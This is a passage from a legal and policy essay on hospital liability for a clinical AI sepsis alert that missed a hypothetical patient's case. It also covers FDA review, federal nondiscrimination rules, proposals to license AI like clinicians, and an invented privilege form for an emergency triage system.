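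Hale could instead rely on the on-call doctor's malpractice, which would formally satisfy the requirement. But what the hospital failed to vet was the alert, and nobody claims that it was careless in appointing the doctor. A court would have to combine one party's malpractice with the hospital's carelessness about something else, which courts have not done in the credentialing cases.

Palmieri and colleagues also point out that hospitals rely on state licensing agencies when they judge doctors, and that no such agency exists for AI. A licence leaves the hospital much to decide, but it rules out people with no medical training, and a hospital buying an alert often has no equivalent check.

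### AI as equipment

Hospitals have long had to keep their equipment safe and adequate, and a judge can treat a purchased alert as equipment without relying on an analogy. Hashimoto and colleagues write that a hospital must vet an AI system before adopting it, make sure it suits the hospital's patients, and keep monitoring it. They say a hospital could breach its duty to provide safe equipment if it fails to install updates or to withdraw a system that performs badly.

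Mello and Guha describe two cases of this kind. In *Ambrose v. St. Joseph's Hospital of Atlanta*, patients alleged that the hospital had harmed them by failing to update the software on a surgical microscope. Because the software managed administrative functions, they could sue for ordinary negligence instead of medical malpractice. In *Seargeant v. Orthopedic Associates Medical Clinic*, an infusion pump delivered a lethal dose of morphine after someone made an error reprogramming it. The claim was against the doctors, a technician and the clinic.

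An ordinary negligence claim would suit Hale because she would not have to prove that a clinician departed from professional standards. But an alert that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis is closer to diagnosis than a microscope's software is, so a court might still treat her claim as malpractice.

The incident reports gave the hospital actual notice of two misses. Without them, Hale would have to argue that the hospital should have tested the alert itself, and courts have been unsure how far that duty goes. In *Parker v. St. Vincent Hospital* (1996), a New Mexico appeals court held that a hospital was not strictly liable, meaning liable regardless of fault, for defectively designed artificial jaw joints that the treating doctor had selected. It left open whether the hospital had a duty to investigate the implants. The judges worried that a hospital would only be repeating the work of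 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical devices, and would have far fewer patients to learn from.

Hale's case is stronger than Parker's because the hospital, not her doctor, selected the alert, and because many AI tools that support clinical decisions never go through FDA review, so a hospital's own review may not repeat any federal work. The judges' point about numbers still applies, because a 150-bed hospital might see only a few sepsis cases after surgery in a year.

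A harder problem is that the alert was working as the vendor promised, since an alert that catches 80 of every 100 cases misses the other 20. Mello and Guha found that patients struggle when they can show that software made an error but cannot identify the specific defect that caused it. Hale would need evidence that the alert did worse on patients like her, and that a careful hospital would have responded in a way that would have saved her.

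Invented figures show how demanding this is. Suppose that the alert catches only 40 of every 100 sepsis cases after surgery, and that a careful hospital would have discovered this and switched to one that catches 80, including the same 40. The better alert would have caught 40 of the 60 cases the old one misses. Hale was one of those 60, so it would have had a two-in-three chance of catching her sepsis. That is enough in a civil case, where the standard of proof is "more likely than not."

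Now suppose the old alert catches 65 of every 100 cases. It misses 35, and the better alert would have caught 15 of those, or 43 percent. Hale loses on this point, although her hospital was just as careless as in the first version. Even in the first version, she must prove that the nurse and doctor would have acted on the page in time to save her kidneys.

A careful hospital might also have bought no alert at all. Nobody would have paged the nurse then either, which puts Hale in the same position as the patient in the 1975 Michigan case, whose hospital would have appointed the neurosurgeon anyway. Her best answer is that the alert itself caused harm, because its low score reassured the doctor.

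### AI as procedure

On the third route, Hale's lawyers would criticise the hospital's rules. The hospital had no policy requiring a local test, nobody was responsible for reading incident reports about software, and nobody had told doctors how much a low score meant. The lawyers would have to show that the hospital knew, or had reason to know, that its rules were inadequate. That is easier to prove once an authoritative body has published advice on the subject.

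In 2025 the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of clinicians, companies and other interested organisations, issued voluntary guidance on AI that covers testing on local patients and continued monitoring. Palmieri and colleagues argue that the guidance could affect liability even though the Joint Commission had not made it a condition of accreditation. Courts draw partly on persuasive guidance from reputable organisations when deciding whether doctors and hospitals took reasonable care.

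This argument fits Darling's case, in which accreditation standards were evidence but not conclusive. Voluntary guidance should carry less weight than an accreditation standard, because a hospital can ignore it and remain accredited. A hospital could also cite its limited resources, which Palmieri and colleagues note courts may take into account. They add that nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and that many of these will buy off-the-shelf products and trust the vendor. The on-call doctor could use the guidance to argue that checking the alert was the hospital's job, not his.

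More documents like these may follow. The American Medical Association's *Medical Staff Oversight of Hospital Augmented Intelligence* (2026), a resolution that the physician Matthew Gold proposed in April, would recommend regular meetings where doctors review every patient whose care involved AI recommendations. A hospital's own policy could be more damaging than any of these documents. If Hale's hospital had promised in writing to test every alert within 90 days and then failed to, her lawyers could use the broken promise as Frigo's lawyers used Silver Cross's rules on surgical training.

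Hale may also have an easier time than Corey did in Pennsylvania, where the court looked for evidence of systemic negligence and found only criticism of a nurse and a doctor. Hale's hospital uses the same alert, with the same settings, on every ward, so a decision not to test it is hard to describe as one clinician's mistake, provided her expert criticises how the hospital chose and reviewed the software.

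Causation is again the weak point. The lack of a policy did not injure Hale directly, so she has to show that a proper policy would have led someone to fix the alert, or warn the surgical wards about it, before June. The spring incident reports make this plausible. Without them, the jury would have to guess what a committee would have found if there had been one.

| Route | What the hospital must have known | What Hale must show | Where the claim is weakest |
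|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | What a reasonable inquiry before purchase, or a later review, would have revealed | The hospital vetted the alert less carefully than it should have | Software cannot commit malpractice |
| Equipment | A fault, from reports or reasonable inspection | The alert was unsafe for patients like her, and a better choice would have saved her | A miss is not proof of a defect |
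| Procedure | That its rules on AI were inadequate, or that staff were ignoring them | A proper rule would have led to a fix in time | The link between a missing policy and the injury |

Courts are most likely to accept the equipment claim because it requires the least change to existing law. The guidance relevant to the procedure claim could also be evidence of how a careful hospital inspects its equipment. Hale's lawyers would probably plead both claims. They could use the language of credentialing to describe what the hospital should have checked, without asking the judge to treat the alert as a doctor.

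### The doctor, the model and the logs

Whichever route Hale takes, the hospital will argue that a doctor made the final decision. Courts have often accepted similar arguments from software companies. In *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* (2023), doctors relied on a heart-screening program that rated a young patient's result normal, although the patient had relatives born with heart defects. The patient died weeks later. According to Mello and Guha, the claim against the doctors went forward on the allegation that they should have examined the program's output or reached the right answer independently. The court dismissed the ordinary negligence claim against the developer, partly because its licensing agreement left final decisions to the doctors and partly because it was not a "healthcare provider" under state law.

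The argument is less convincing when an alert fails to go off. A doctor can weigh a wrong recommendation and reject it, but nobody on the ward decides to accept a missing alert. Hospitals buy these systems because nurses cannot watch every patient continuously. In Hale's case the doctor did look at the score, so a jury might well find him partly at fault. That would not necessarily clear the hospital, because juries can divide the blame, as Johnson's did.

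The second difficulty is that no one may be able to explain why the alert missed her. Many AI models have no readable rules, so an expert cannot identify the one that failed. Stanford HAI's *Who's at Fault when AI Fails in Health Care?* (2024), a report of a talk by Mello, notes that a poor model nobody can interpret may be less likely to lead to a lawsuit than a better one that is easy to understand, because lawyers struggle to prove that the poor one caused the injury.

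A claim about vetting avoids part of this problem. Frigo's lawyers compared Kirchner's record with the hospital's requirements and did not need to explain how the surgeon made decisions. Hale could likewise rely on how often the alert missed surgical patients, without explaining how it calculated their scores. But the hospital never measured this, so her experts would need the software and the data to run the alert on old records.

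They would also need records from that night, including her hourly scores, the data the alert received and the version that was running. If the alert runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor may hold all of these. Hale's lawyers could subpoena them, but the vendor might have deleted the logs or updated the software. Berz argues that English courts can draw adverse inferences when a party fails to preserve or disclose information under its control, so a defendant should not benefit from gaps it created. American judges can take a similar approach to lost evidence. But the hospital will say it never controlled the vendor's logs, which may be true if its contract gave it no right to them.

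For this reason, Mello advises hospitals to record exactly which model version and software package they use. It is unclear whether peer review privilege could keep the hospital's own tests of the alert out of court, since legislatures designed it for reviews of clinicians.

### Matching the vetting to the tool

Mello and Guha advise hospitals to assess each AI tool separately when deciding whether to adopt it and how closely to monitor it. They suggest considering four factors: how likely the tool is to make errors and of what kind, how likely people or another system are to catch those errors in time, how much harm the errors could do, and how likely an injured patient is to win compensation.

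Hale's alert is risky on the first three counts. The hospital didn't know its error rate on surgical patients, staff had no output to check when it didn't fire, and untreated sepsis can kill. A tool that drafts notes from a consultation may make more mistakes, but the doctor can read the draft before signing it. On this reasoning, the hospital should have put far more effort into testing the alert than into testing the note-drafting tool.

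The fourth factor measures the hospital's legal exposure, not the danger to patients. If opaque tools are harder to sue over, a hospital that gave this factor much weight would test them less, although they may need more testing. A hospital that wants to protect its patients should rely on the first three factors.

Mello and Guha also recommend bargaining over the contract. In 2024 they saw a buyer's market, with many developers competing for hospitals' business and patient data. They advise hospitals to require information on how the developer validated the model, what it assumes about its input data, and how to audit it. They also recommend indemnification clauses, in which one party promises to cover some of the other's losses. The developer might agree to pay for errors in the model's output, and the hospital for errors from poor deployment or misuse. The contract can also require a minimum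 amount of insurance, because a small company without it may be unable to pay what it promised.

Hashimoto and colleagues note that vendors use disclaimers and indemnity clauses to shift risk to hospitals. Even a good clause can be disputed. If a jury awarded Hale $2 million against the hospital, the hospital would say that the alert's output was wrong, and the vendor would reply that it had tested the alert on medical patients and the hospital chose to use it on surgical ones. The dispute would affect who ultimately pays, but not Hale's claim, because she did not sign the contract.

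### The federal rule on discriminatory tools

Federal regulation already imposes one duty to vet AI, although it covers discrimination, not accuracy in general. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, including nearly all hospitals. In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule under Section 1557 that includes a provision on "patient care decision support tools" (45 CFR 92.210). The term covers any tool, automated or not, that a hospital uses to support clinical decisions, so it includes Hale's alert.

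A hospital must not discriminate through its use of these tools. The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) also gives it "an ongoing duty to make reasonable efforts to identify" tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. For each one it finds, it must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination. The general ban took effect in July 2024, and the duties to identify tools and reduce risk took effect on 1 May 2025.

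*Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies*, a January 2025 letter from the HHS Office for Civil Rights, explains how the office would judge reasonable efforts. It would consider the hospital's size and resources, the information available at the time, whether the hospital used the tool as the developer intended or customised it, what the developer had disclosed, and whether the hospital had a process for evaluating its tools. One example is an equation for kidney function that gives different results for Black and non-Black patients and has led to fewer referrals of Black patients to specialists. A hospital could switch to a version that does not use race, or make sure staff still refer the patients the equation affects.

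Hale's alert uses age, so the hospital should have identified the alert and considered whether it treated older patients unfairly. It could have asked the vendor for a list of inputs, searched the medical literature, or audited the alert's performance in use. Any of these might have exposed the alert's weakness on surgical patients, but the hospital could also comply without learning how often the alert missed sepsis. The duties to identify and mitigate apply only to tools that use at least one of the six characteristics as an input, however inaccurate other tools may be. If the hospital had done nothing, Hale's lawyers could offer the rule as evidence of what was feasible, as Darling's lawyers did with the state licensing regulations.

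The rule, Section 92.210, appears to still be in force. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the parts of the 2024 regulation that extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity. Section 92.210 is not among the affected provisions listed in a June notice in the Federal Register (2026), and according to the notice, the rest of the regulation remains in force.

Enforcement may be weaker than the text suggests, however. On 23 July 2026 HHS ended disparate-impact liability under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race, colour and national origin. Disparate-impact liability applies to practices that disadvantage a group unintentionally. The announcement does not mention Section 1557, but that section's ban on race discrimination relies on Title VI. When an AI system performs worse for one group, it is usually unintentional, so hospitals can probably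 expect less pressure over race from the office than the 2025 letter implied.

### Who else could carry the duty

The American Medical Association, which represents doctors, would put more of the liability on developers. Its policy is that liability should fall on whoever is best placed to know an AI system's risks and prevent harm. Under the policy, developers of autonomous systems that screen, diagnose or treat patients must accept liability for the systems' failures and carry suitable insurance. Digital Diagnostics, which makes an autonomous test for diabetic eye disease, already does this. The policy would also protect doctors who had no reason to know of problems with a tool, and hold anyone who mandates an AI system liable if the mandate prevents others from reducing the risk.

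Hale's alert advises nurses and doctors and does not act alone, so the rule on autonomous systems would not clearly apply. The policy does not excuse hospitals either, since it also tells them not to use AI whose risks they cannot mitigate. Hale would have difficulty suing the developer anyway. Mello and Guha found that courts have been reluctant to apply product liability law to software because it is not a tangible object. Federal law can also block a claim. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court barred state-law claims over the safety of a device that had passed the FDA's strictest review. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court had allowed such claims for devices that went through the easier and much more common route, in which the maker shows that its product is equivalent to an existing one.

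Others would leave the duty with the doctor. Hashimoto and colleagues write that surgeons generally accept ultimate responsibility for the patient, and that judges have expected doctors to verify critical information regardless of a tool's output. A surgeon who follows a recommendation that a prudent colleague would have recognised as wrong can be negligent. This works reasonably well when the doctor can check the recommendation against the patient, but poorly for Hale's alert, because her doctor had no way to measure its error rate across hundreds of patients. Berz would keep clinicians accountable for bedside decisions but move some of the burden of justifying an AI system to those who design, approve and endorse it.

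A more radical proposal is to treat the developer, the hospital and possibly the doctor as one group, any of whom could have to pay Hale in full. It extends a 2014 suggestion by David Vladeck, a law professor at Georgetown University, that the companies behind a driverless car could be liable as a common enterprise. Hale would have to prove that the AI system caused her injury, but not who was at fault. That would solve her problem with the logs, since the developer and the hospital would have to settle between themselves whose error it was. But a hospital that had tested the alert thoroughly could have to pay for the developer's mistake, which is close to the "guarantor" role that Flaherty feared in Thompson's case.

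The argument for putting the duty on the hospital is the one Justice Work made in Elam's case. The hospital chose the alert, set it up, received the incident reports and could have switched it off, while Hale could do none of these things. Palmieri and colleagues object that it makes little sense for thousands of hospitals to repeat the same evaluation when one authority could do most of the work once. That is a good argument against making each hospital evaluate every product from scratch, but a national test of the alert would not have shown the hospital that its own nurses had reported two missed cases.

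## Checking an AI system's credentials and setting its privileges

Ruth Hale's hospital accepted the vendor's figure of 80 cases in every 100 and switched on the sepsis alert in every ward. If it had treated the alert like an application from Dr. Petrie, it would have checked the figure with someone other than the vendor and then decided which patients the alert could cover.

### What a hospital can verify

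Dr. Petrie's hospital writes to her medical school to confirm her degree because an applicant's own copy of a diploma proves little. A hospital buying an AI system has fewer independent sources to check with, since most of the paperwork comes from the company selling it.

| Credential | What counts as verification | What is only the vendor's word |
|---|---|---|
| FDA clearance | The hospital finds the decision in the FDA's public database and reads the use it covers | "FDA-registered" in a brochure, or a statement that the product needs no clearance |
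| Validation studies | A study by people with no stake in the product, on a stated version and similar patients | A white paper or a single accuracy figure |
| Developer's disclosures | The hospital can confirm a few items itself, such as which data the tool reads | Nearly everything about training data and known risks |
| Software version | The running system records its version with every output | A promise that nothing important has changed |
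| Record elsewhere | Another hospital's own test results, from a hospital the buyer chose | Testimonials and references the vendor picked |

FDA clearance is the easiest credential to confirm. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar, Stern and Mehrotra, 2025) reports that the agency had cleared more than 1,000 AI tools, mostly for narrow tasks. Clearance is good evidence that the FDA examined the product for one stated use, but weak evidence that the product improves care or works on a particular hospital's patients, because makers often need to show only that it is equivalent to an existing product. An image reader cleared for adult chest scans may do badly on children's, so the hospital has to compare the stated use with how it plans to use the product.

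Some tools have no federal record. The FDA does not require licensed practitioners to register as manufacturers when they build a device solely for their own practice, according to Health Law Advisor's *FDA Oversight of AI Software Developed by Health Care Providers*. If a hospital's own doctors wrote an alert, it may have no FDA clearance to look up.

The most useful studies come from hospitals that had no part in building the tool. Alon Bergman, a senior fellow at Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute, cites a sepsis model from the record-software company Epic as proof that good vendor reports do not guarantee good local results. The hospital also has to check which version of the tool, alert threshold and patients a study used. The 80 percent figure from Hale's vendor came from medical patients at teaching hospitals, and publication in a leading journal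 would not have changed that.

Federal rules currently require some developers to disclose more. In December 2023, HHS added transparency requirements to the federal certification that electronic record software can earn. Developers must show users how to use a predictive tool, its known risks and inappropriate uses, and how they maintain it, as Healthcare Dive reported at the time. These disclosures, often called model cards, cover AI that developers supply as part of certified software, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026), so an alert that a hospital buys separately may come without one.

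HHS has proposed to abolish the requirement that developers provide model cards. Its health technology office set out the plan, known as HTI-5, in ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, and still described it as a proposal in August 2026. The requirement would end on the day the government publishes a final rule, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Until then, developers must keep providing the cards. The office's reasons were that nobody had shown the cards to be clinically useful and that the White House wants less regulation of AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. The first reason is weak, because the cards matter most to the people deciding whether to buy an AI system.

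Even a complete model card is the developer's own account, like the application form that Dr. Petrie signs. She can lose her privileges over a misstatement on it, and a hospital can get a similar safeguard by writing the developer's disclosures into the contract. The American Medical Association lists more that developers should disclose before a sale, including where the training data came from and how the product performed at similar hospitals. Its policy advises buyers to think carefully before using a product whose developer withholds this information.

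The version matters because a study or clearance may describe software that the vendor has since replaced. A hospital may need several version numbers, since one company may have built the underlying model, another adjusted it, and a third supplied add-ons. When the system runs on the vendor's servers, the hospital will know about changes only if the contract requires notice or the system reports its version automatically.

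AI has no equivalent of the National Practitioner Data Bank. The FDA publishes reports of malfunctions, but only for medical devices. For other AI tools, the hospital has to call other customers. The minimum checks listed in Johnson v. Misericordia included questioning peers the applicant had not named. A hospital can take the same precaution with AI by asking the vendor for a list of all its customers, choosing several, and asking them how many cases the tool missed and whether anyone has switched it off. Some contracts forbid customers to discuss a product's flaws. The American Medical Association's position is that nobody should pay for AI systems sold on those terms.

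### What the FDA leaves outside its review

A hospital that finds no clearance needs to know why. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency reissued on 29 January, explains which tools for health professionals it does not regulate as devices. Under a 2016 law, software falls outside the definition of a device if it meets all of these conditions:

- it does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing
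- it works with ordinary medical information, such as a lab result or a treatment guideline
- it gives recommendations to a health professional, who makes the decision
- it lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

The main change in 2026 is that the FDA no longer intends to enforce device rules against tools that give a single answer instead of several options, provided that only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the tools meet the other conditions. The agency still regards these tools as devices. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) points out that the agency does not define "clinically appropriate." Another law firm's analysis, Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), describes the change as a softer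 stance within the same overall approach.

Under the guidance, the FDA will not enforce its rules against a tool that estimates a patient's future risk of heart attack or stroke from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but will regulate the same tool if the tool predicts an event in the next 24 hours. The guidance gives no cut-off between the two, as FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* notes. Hale's alert reads routine vital signs and lab results, which are ordinary medical information, but it warns of an emergency within hours. It is probably a device, and her hospital should have asked the vendor for its clearance.

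Vendors make the first judgment about whether their own products are subject to regulation, and they have a reason to decide that they aren't. A Medscape article, reprinted in Awesome Capital's *Should The FDA Require “Clinical Licensure” of AI Tools For Doctors?* (2026), reports that nearly all AI platforms are presented as decision support. A hospital should therefore get the vendor's reasoning in writing and compare it with the four conditions. The FDA has also withdrawn its guidance on the clinical evaluation of software devices, according to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu*, so hospitals have one fewer official reference for judging a vendor's evidence.

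Palmieri and colleagues attribute part of this gap to the FDA's choice to concentrate on AI that acts without a doctor involved. Covering everything else would take a much larger budget. Generative models, which produce text or other new content, are another gap. *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026) reports that the FDA had not authorised one by April 2026. In August the FDA (2026) asked for advice on how to regulate them and received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

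### The cost of vetting the same product everywhere

A state board had already required Dr. Petrie to pass national examinations, so her hospital did not test her on anatomy. AI has no such board, and Palmieri and colleagues object that hospitals therefore repeat one another's work. If 300 hospitals bought Hale's alert and each spent 100 staff hours on the vendor's documents, they would spend 30,000 hours reading the same pages.

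Their separate tests would also be too small. Suppose each hospital sees five cases of sepsis after surgery in a year, and the alert's true detection rate is 40%. By chance, it would catch at least three of the five at about a third of the hospitals, and staff there might conclude that it works. If the 300 hospitals pooled their 1,500 cases, they could estimate the true rate to within about three percentage points.

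In October 2026, provider groups were lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Developers do know their models best, but a hospital that relied only on their evaluations would be like one that accepted a clinician's own copy of a diploma without verifying it.

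### Licensing AI as a practitioner

Bressman, Shachar, Stern and Mehrotra would create the missing licence. Morrell, Shachar and Weiss had earlier worked on a similar idea in *The oversight of autonomous artificial intelligence*, which was to oversee autonomous AI the way states oversee nurse practitioners. *From Software to Practitioner* (Dattani, 2025) summarises why the 2025 article by Bressman et al. finds device review a poor fit for generative models. The FDA reviews a fixed product once, but developers keep updating these models. It expects a narrow label, but a single model might read scans, set drug doses and counsel patients. It also assumes one responsible manufacturer, which is hard to identify when several companies contribute to a product.

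An article published by Penn LDI sets out the proposal's comparison between licensing AI models and licensing clinicians. Before getting a licence, a model would have to pass technical tests of defined competencies, which the article likens to national board examinations. It would then work under supervision in accredited "implementation centers", as a doctor does in residency. The licence would set a scope of practice, meaning which functions the model may perform, for which patients, and with how much autonomy.

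Each hospital would still credential the model. The hospital's AI committee would vet the local installation, grant privileges within the licensed scope, and monitor local quality measures. If the model's performance fell below a threshold, the committee would withdraw a privilege or turn the model off. Developers would rerun updated benchmarks every year and report clinical results. Digital boards would handle complaints and could put a model on probation, require a fix, or revoke its licence, and a public database would list disciplined models. Ideally, a new federal board would run this system, while the FDA would keep its role before release and state medical boards would handle discipline.

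The supervising clinician and the hospital would be liable for restricted licences and higher-risk functions. Developers would become liable where a model acts more independently on lower-risk tasks. Hale's alert performs a high-risk function under supervision, so under this part of the proposal she would sue the same people as now.

Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) raised some of the objections in the same journal, in *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*. They liked the flexibility of the idea but thought some central regulation would still have to assess a model's dangers before release. Keeping the FDA's role answers much of this, although the FDA would have to start reviewing products that it does not review now. Rittenberg and colleagues also doubted whether anyone could build boards with enough expertise in AI. The proposal would have health systems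 with AI expertise run the supervised pilots, but it would still rely on state medical boards for discipline.

An exam for doctors covers only a small part of what they need to know, but it works because a person who answers those questions well can usually do much else. Liam McCoy, a neurology resident and AI ethicist at the University of Alberta, pointed out in the Medscape article that a model can excel at one test and fail abysmally at another, which he called a "fragile frontier", so regulators would need tests designed for AI. Bressman agrees that passing a board-style exam "is no longer a meaningful benchmark", and wants regulators to test models before release for invented facts, excessive agreement with the user, and unpredictable variation.

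Supporters of licensing disagree on this point. Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel proposed in April 2026 that an autonomous system should score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three parts of the US medical licensing examination. The system would then work under supervision in the clinic, and its licence would need renewal every year or two. Given McCoy's argument, the examination could exclude poor systems but would do little to identify good ones, so the supervised period would have to provide most of the evidence.

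Another objection is that licensing doesn't work very well for people. The Health Care Blog (2023) argued that doctors have ongoing oversight only "in theory". The proposed AI licence would be stricter in one respect, because developers can rerun a benchmark every year far more cheaply than a board can re-examine every surgeon. The Paragon Health Institute, by contrast, warns that badly designed rules can delay lifesaving devices and add compliance costs even where a product's unpredictability harms nobody.

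Licensing can also be used to speed up adoption. The Cicero Institute's model bill, *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), would have each state license companies that provide clinical AI services. Each licence would specify the service's level of autonomy and the severity of the conditions it handles. A state would have to decide within 90 days of a complete application, and courts would presume that an AI service is allowed unless someone identifies a specific risk. The bill's reference table requires a licence for tools that give advice in critical, time-sensitive conditions. But its definitions exempt tools that only advise a licensed professional who remains responsible for the decision, so Hale's alert might not need a licence.

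Bergman and his co-authors want Congress to create a federal Office of Clinical AI Oversight, and developers are also lobbying for a national licence, according to GRIP's *AI firms push national licensing system amid clinical liability questions*. At least 47 states are considering more than 250 bills on clinical AI, according to an opinion article published in STAT News (2026) in May. With any of these licences, hospitals would not have to investigate general questions about a product themselves, but they would still have to find out how it performs with their own records, staff and patients.

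### Private laboratories and shared reviews

The Coalition for Health AI, which wrote the voluntary guidance with the Joint Commission, proposed a network of private assurance laboratories to vet products. Hospitals could then rely on the results without waiting for Congress to create a licensing board. According to Palmieri and colleagues, the Biden administration was aligned with this approach, but the Trump administration opposes it. The fear is that a private coalition with many industry members could entrench the dominant vendors and become an unofficial regulator.

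The fear of a private regulator would apply equally to the Joint Commission, which hospital and medical associations founded. The worry about dominant vendors is more serious, because a large developer that helps write the tests could favour its own products. Unlike a licensing board, a laboratory could not stop a vendor from selling a product that failed, and if vendors paid for the tests, they could look for a lenient laboratory.

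Hospitals could also share the work directly, as Medicare already allows for remote radiologists. A similar written agreement could let a 150-bed hospital use a large hospital's review of the same software version if the small hospital reported missed cases and other harm back. The small hospital would still have to check whether its patients resembled those in the review. No such rule exists for AI, so a hospital that relied on another's review would remain fully responsible for the decision.

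### A privilege form for a triage system

Once the hospital has verified the system's credentials, it has to decide what the system may do. Suppose Dr. Petrie's hospital wants software for its emergency department, where nurses triage arriving patients, or sort them by urgency. The product, ED-Sort, and this form are both invented.

| Item | Privilege granted |
|---|---|
| Task | Suggest an urgency level from 1 (needs care at once) to 5 (can wait) |
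| Patients included | Adults who walk in and can describe their symptoms |
| Patients excluded | Under-18s; anyone pregnant or who gave birth in the past six weeks; ambulance arrivals; people in a mental health crisis; people who need an interpreter |
| Setting | Front triage desk, with a triage nurse on duty. Not the telephone line or the urgent care clinic |
| Software version | ED-Sort 4.2, with the settings of 4 January 2027. Any change suspends the privilege until the hospital has reviewed it |
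| May do alone | Read age, symptoms, vital signs and past diagnoses; display a level; move a patient up the queue by one level and page the charge nurse |
| May not do | Move anyone down the queue, send anyone home, order tests or message patients |
| Supervision | The triage nurse confirms or changes every level. The charge nurse can switch the system off. The department's medical director is accountable for its use |
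| Must hand over | When a vital sign is missing, the patient was here in the past 72 hours, the records connection fails, or its level and the nurse's differ by two or more. A nurse then decides without it |
| Dates | 1 February 2027 to 31 January 2028, with focused evaluation (FPPE) for the first 90 days |

The system may move patients up the queue but not down, because wrongly moving someone down could leave a person with a heart attack in the waiting room, whereas wrongly moving someone up makes other patients wait longer. The hospital has to count the upward moves too, because a system that moved up half the patients would be useless.

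In this example, the excluded groups are those on which the vendor had little or no data. If ED-Sort does shorten the wait for urgent patients, those who need an interpreter will not benefit. The hospital could run a silent trial on these groups, scoring the system's suggestions without showing them to staff, and then consider extending the privilege.

The form also shows what the hospital should look for in an FDA clearance. ED-Sort gives one answer in an urgent situation and can act on it without approval, so it is probably a device. If the vendor obtained clearance only for suggesting a level, the FDA has not reviewed the feature that moves patients up the queue. The hospital would have to find other evidence for that feature or turn it off.

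The amount of evidence a hospital demands should depend on how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do, two factors the FDA uses in its August discussion paper. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports this approach. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) also proposes that a system earn autonomy in stages, first only monitoring and raising alerts, then making recommendations that people review, and finally acting within narrow limits. By that standard, ED-Sort should not move patients at all in its first weeks. A cautious hospital would start with suggestions only and add the queue feature after seeing the results.

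Dr. Petrie's privileges can last three years, but ED-Sort's expire after one year, or sooner if the software changes. The term is shorter because a vendor can replace a model in an evening, while a surgeon's abilities are unlikely to change that quickly. The hospital can also enforce ED-Sort's privileges more strictly than hers. It can configure the software not to run for a child or an ambulance arrival, instead of relying on a nurse to check a roster.

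### Who should decide

A hospital's medical staff recommends a clinician's privileges and the board decides. The American Medical Association wants doctors to keep a central role when the technology is AI. Its general policy on hospitals gives the medical staff primary responsibility for credentialing, privileging and patient safety, and a separate policy, H-225.940, covers AI and the medical staff. The proposal with the same title, printed in the American Medical Association's *Augmented Intelligence and Organized Medical Staff* (2024), said medical staffs have a duty to protect safety and a "unique opportunity" to make sure AI benefits care.

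Others would give the decision to a separate AI committee. Guidance from the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI recommends one that includes clinicians, hospital leaders, and staff from IT, compliance, safety and privacy. Bressman and his co-authors would also let such committees grant local privileges. A committee of surgeons and physicians may not notice that a lab system records potassium in different units than the model expects. Nurses would be ED-Sort's main users, but the medical staff consists mostly of doctors. Another American Medical Association policy calls for a "qualified human" at key points in decisions that AI influences and defines that person as a licensed doctor, which, read literally, would exclude the nurses who do triage.

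The best argument for the medical staff is that, under the association's policy, the criteria for privileges must depend on clinical quality and not on economics. An AI committee that includes executives may be under pressure to approve a product that saves money or that the hospital has already bought. *FDA approval for AI isn’t working. What about medical licenses instead?* (Trang, 2025) quotes Maulin Shah, chief medical information officer at the Providence health system, as saying, "There’s pressure to get this stuff into people’s hands".

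Splitting the work seems more sensible than choosing one body. The AI committee could verify the credentials, the version and the data connections. Emergency doctors and nurses could write the form's lines on patients, supervision and handover, and the medical staff could then recommend the form to the board. Each group might assume another has checked the evidence, as happened at Misericordia, where the board approved a surgeon whom no working committee had examined. One named person should therefore sign for each part, though the board remains responsible for the result.

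### Why broad privileges are hard to test

ED-Sort does one job, so the hospital can test it on a few hundred past arrivals and compare the levels it assigns with what happened to the patients. A general-purpose language model with a text box is much harder to test, because nobody can list in advance everything staff will ask it. If a hospital picks just 50 likely tasks and six groups of patients, and wants 100 cases of each combination, it needs 30,000 cases. At ten minutes of a doctor's time per answer, judging them would take 5,000 hours, or two and a half years of one doctor's full-time work. A new version of the model could then make the results out of date.

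Hospitals don't test surgeons this thoroughly either. Dr. Petrie's hospital might watch her perform eight operations and then let her treat patients who differ from those eight. Hospitals can generalise from a few cases because a surgeon with one skill tends to have related ones, and because a competent surgeon usually recognises an unfamiliar problem and calls for help. For AI, McCoy's fragile frontier undermines the first assumption, and Bressman's examples of invented facts and excessive agreement undermine the second. Generative models can also give different answers to the same question, so testers would need to ask each question several times.

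Standard benchmarks only partly check an AI system's credentials. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian et al., 2026) lists conditions of real hospital work that simple accuracy scores do not capture, including long exchanges with patients and doctors, incomplete records, and differences between sites and scanners. A model might answer written questions about sepsis almost perfectly but miss a case when half the lab results have not arrived.

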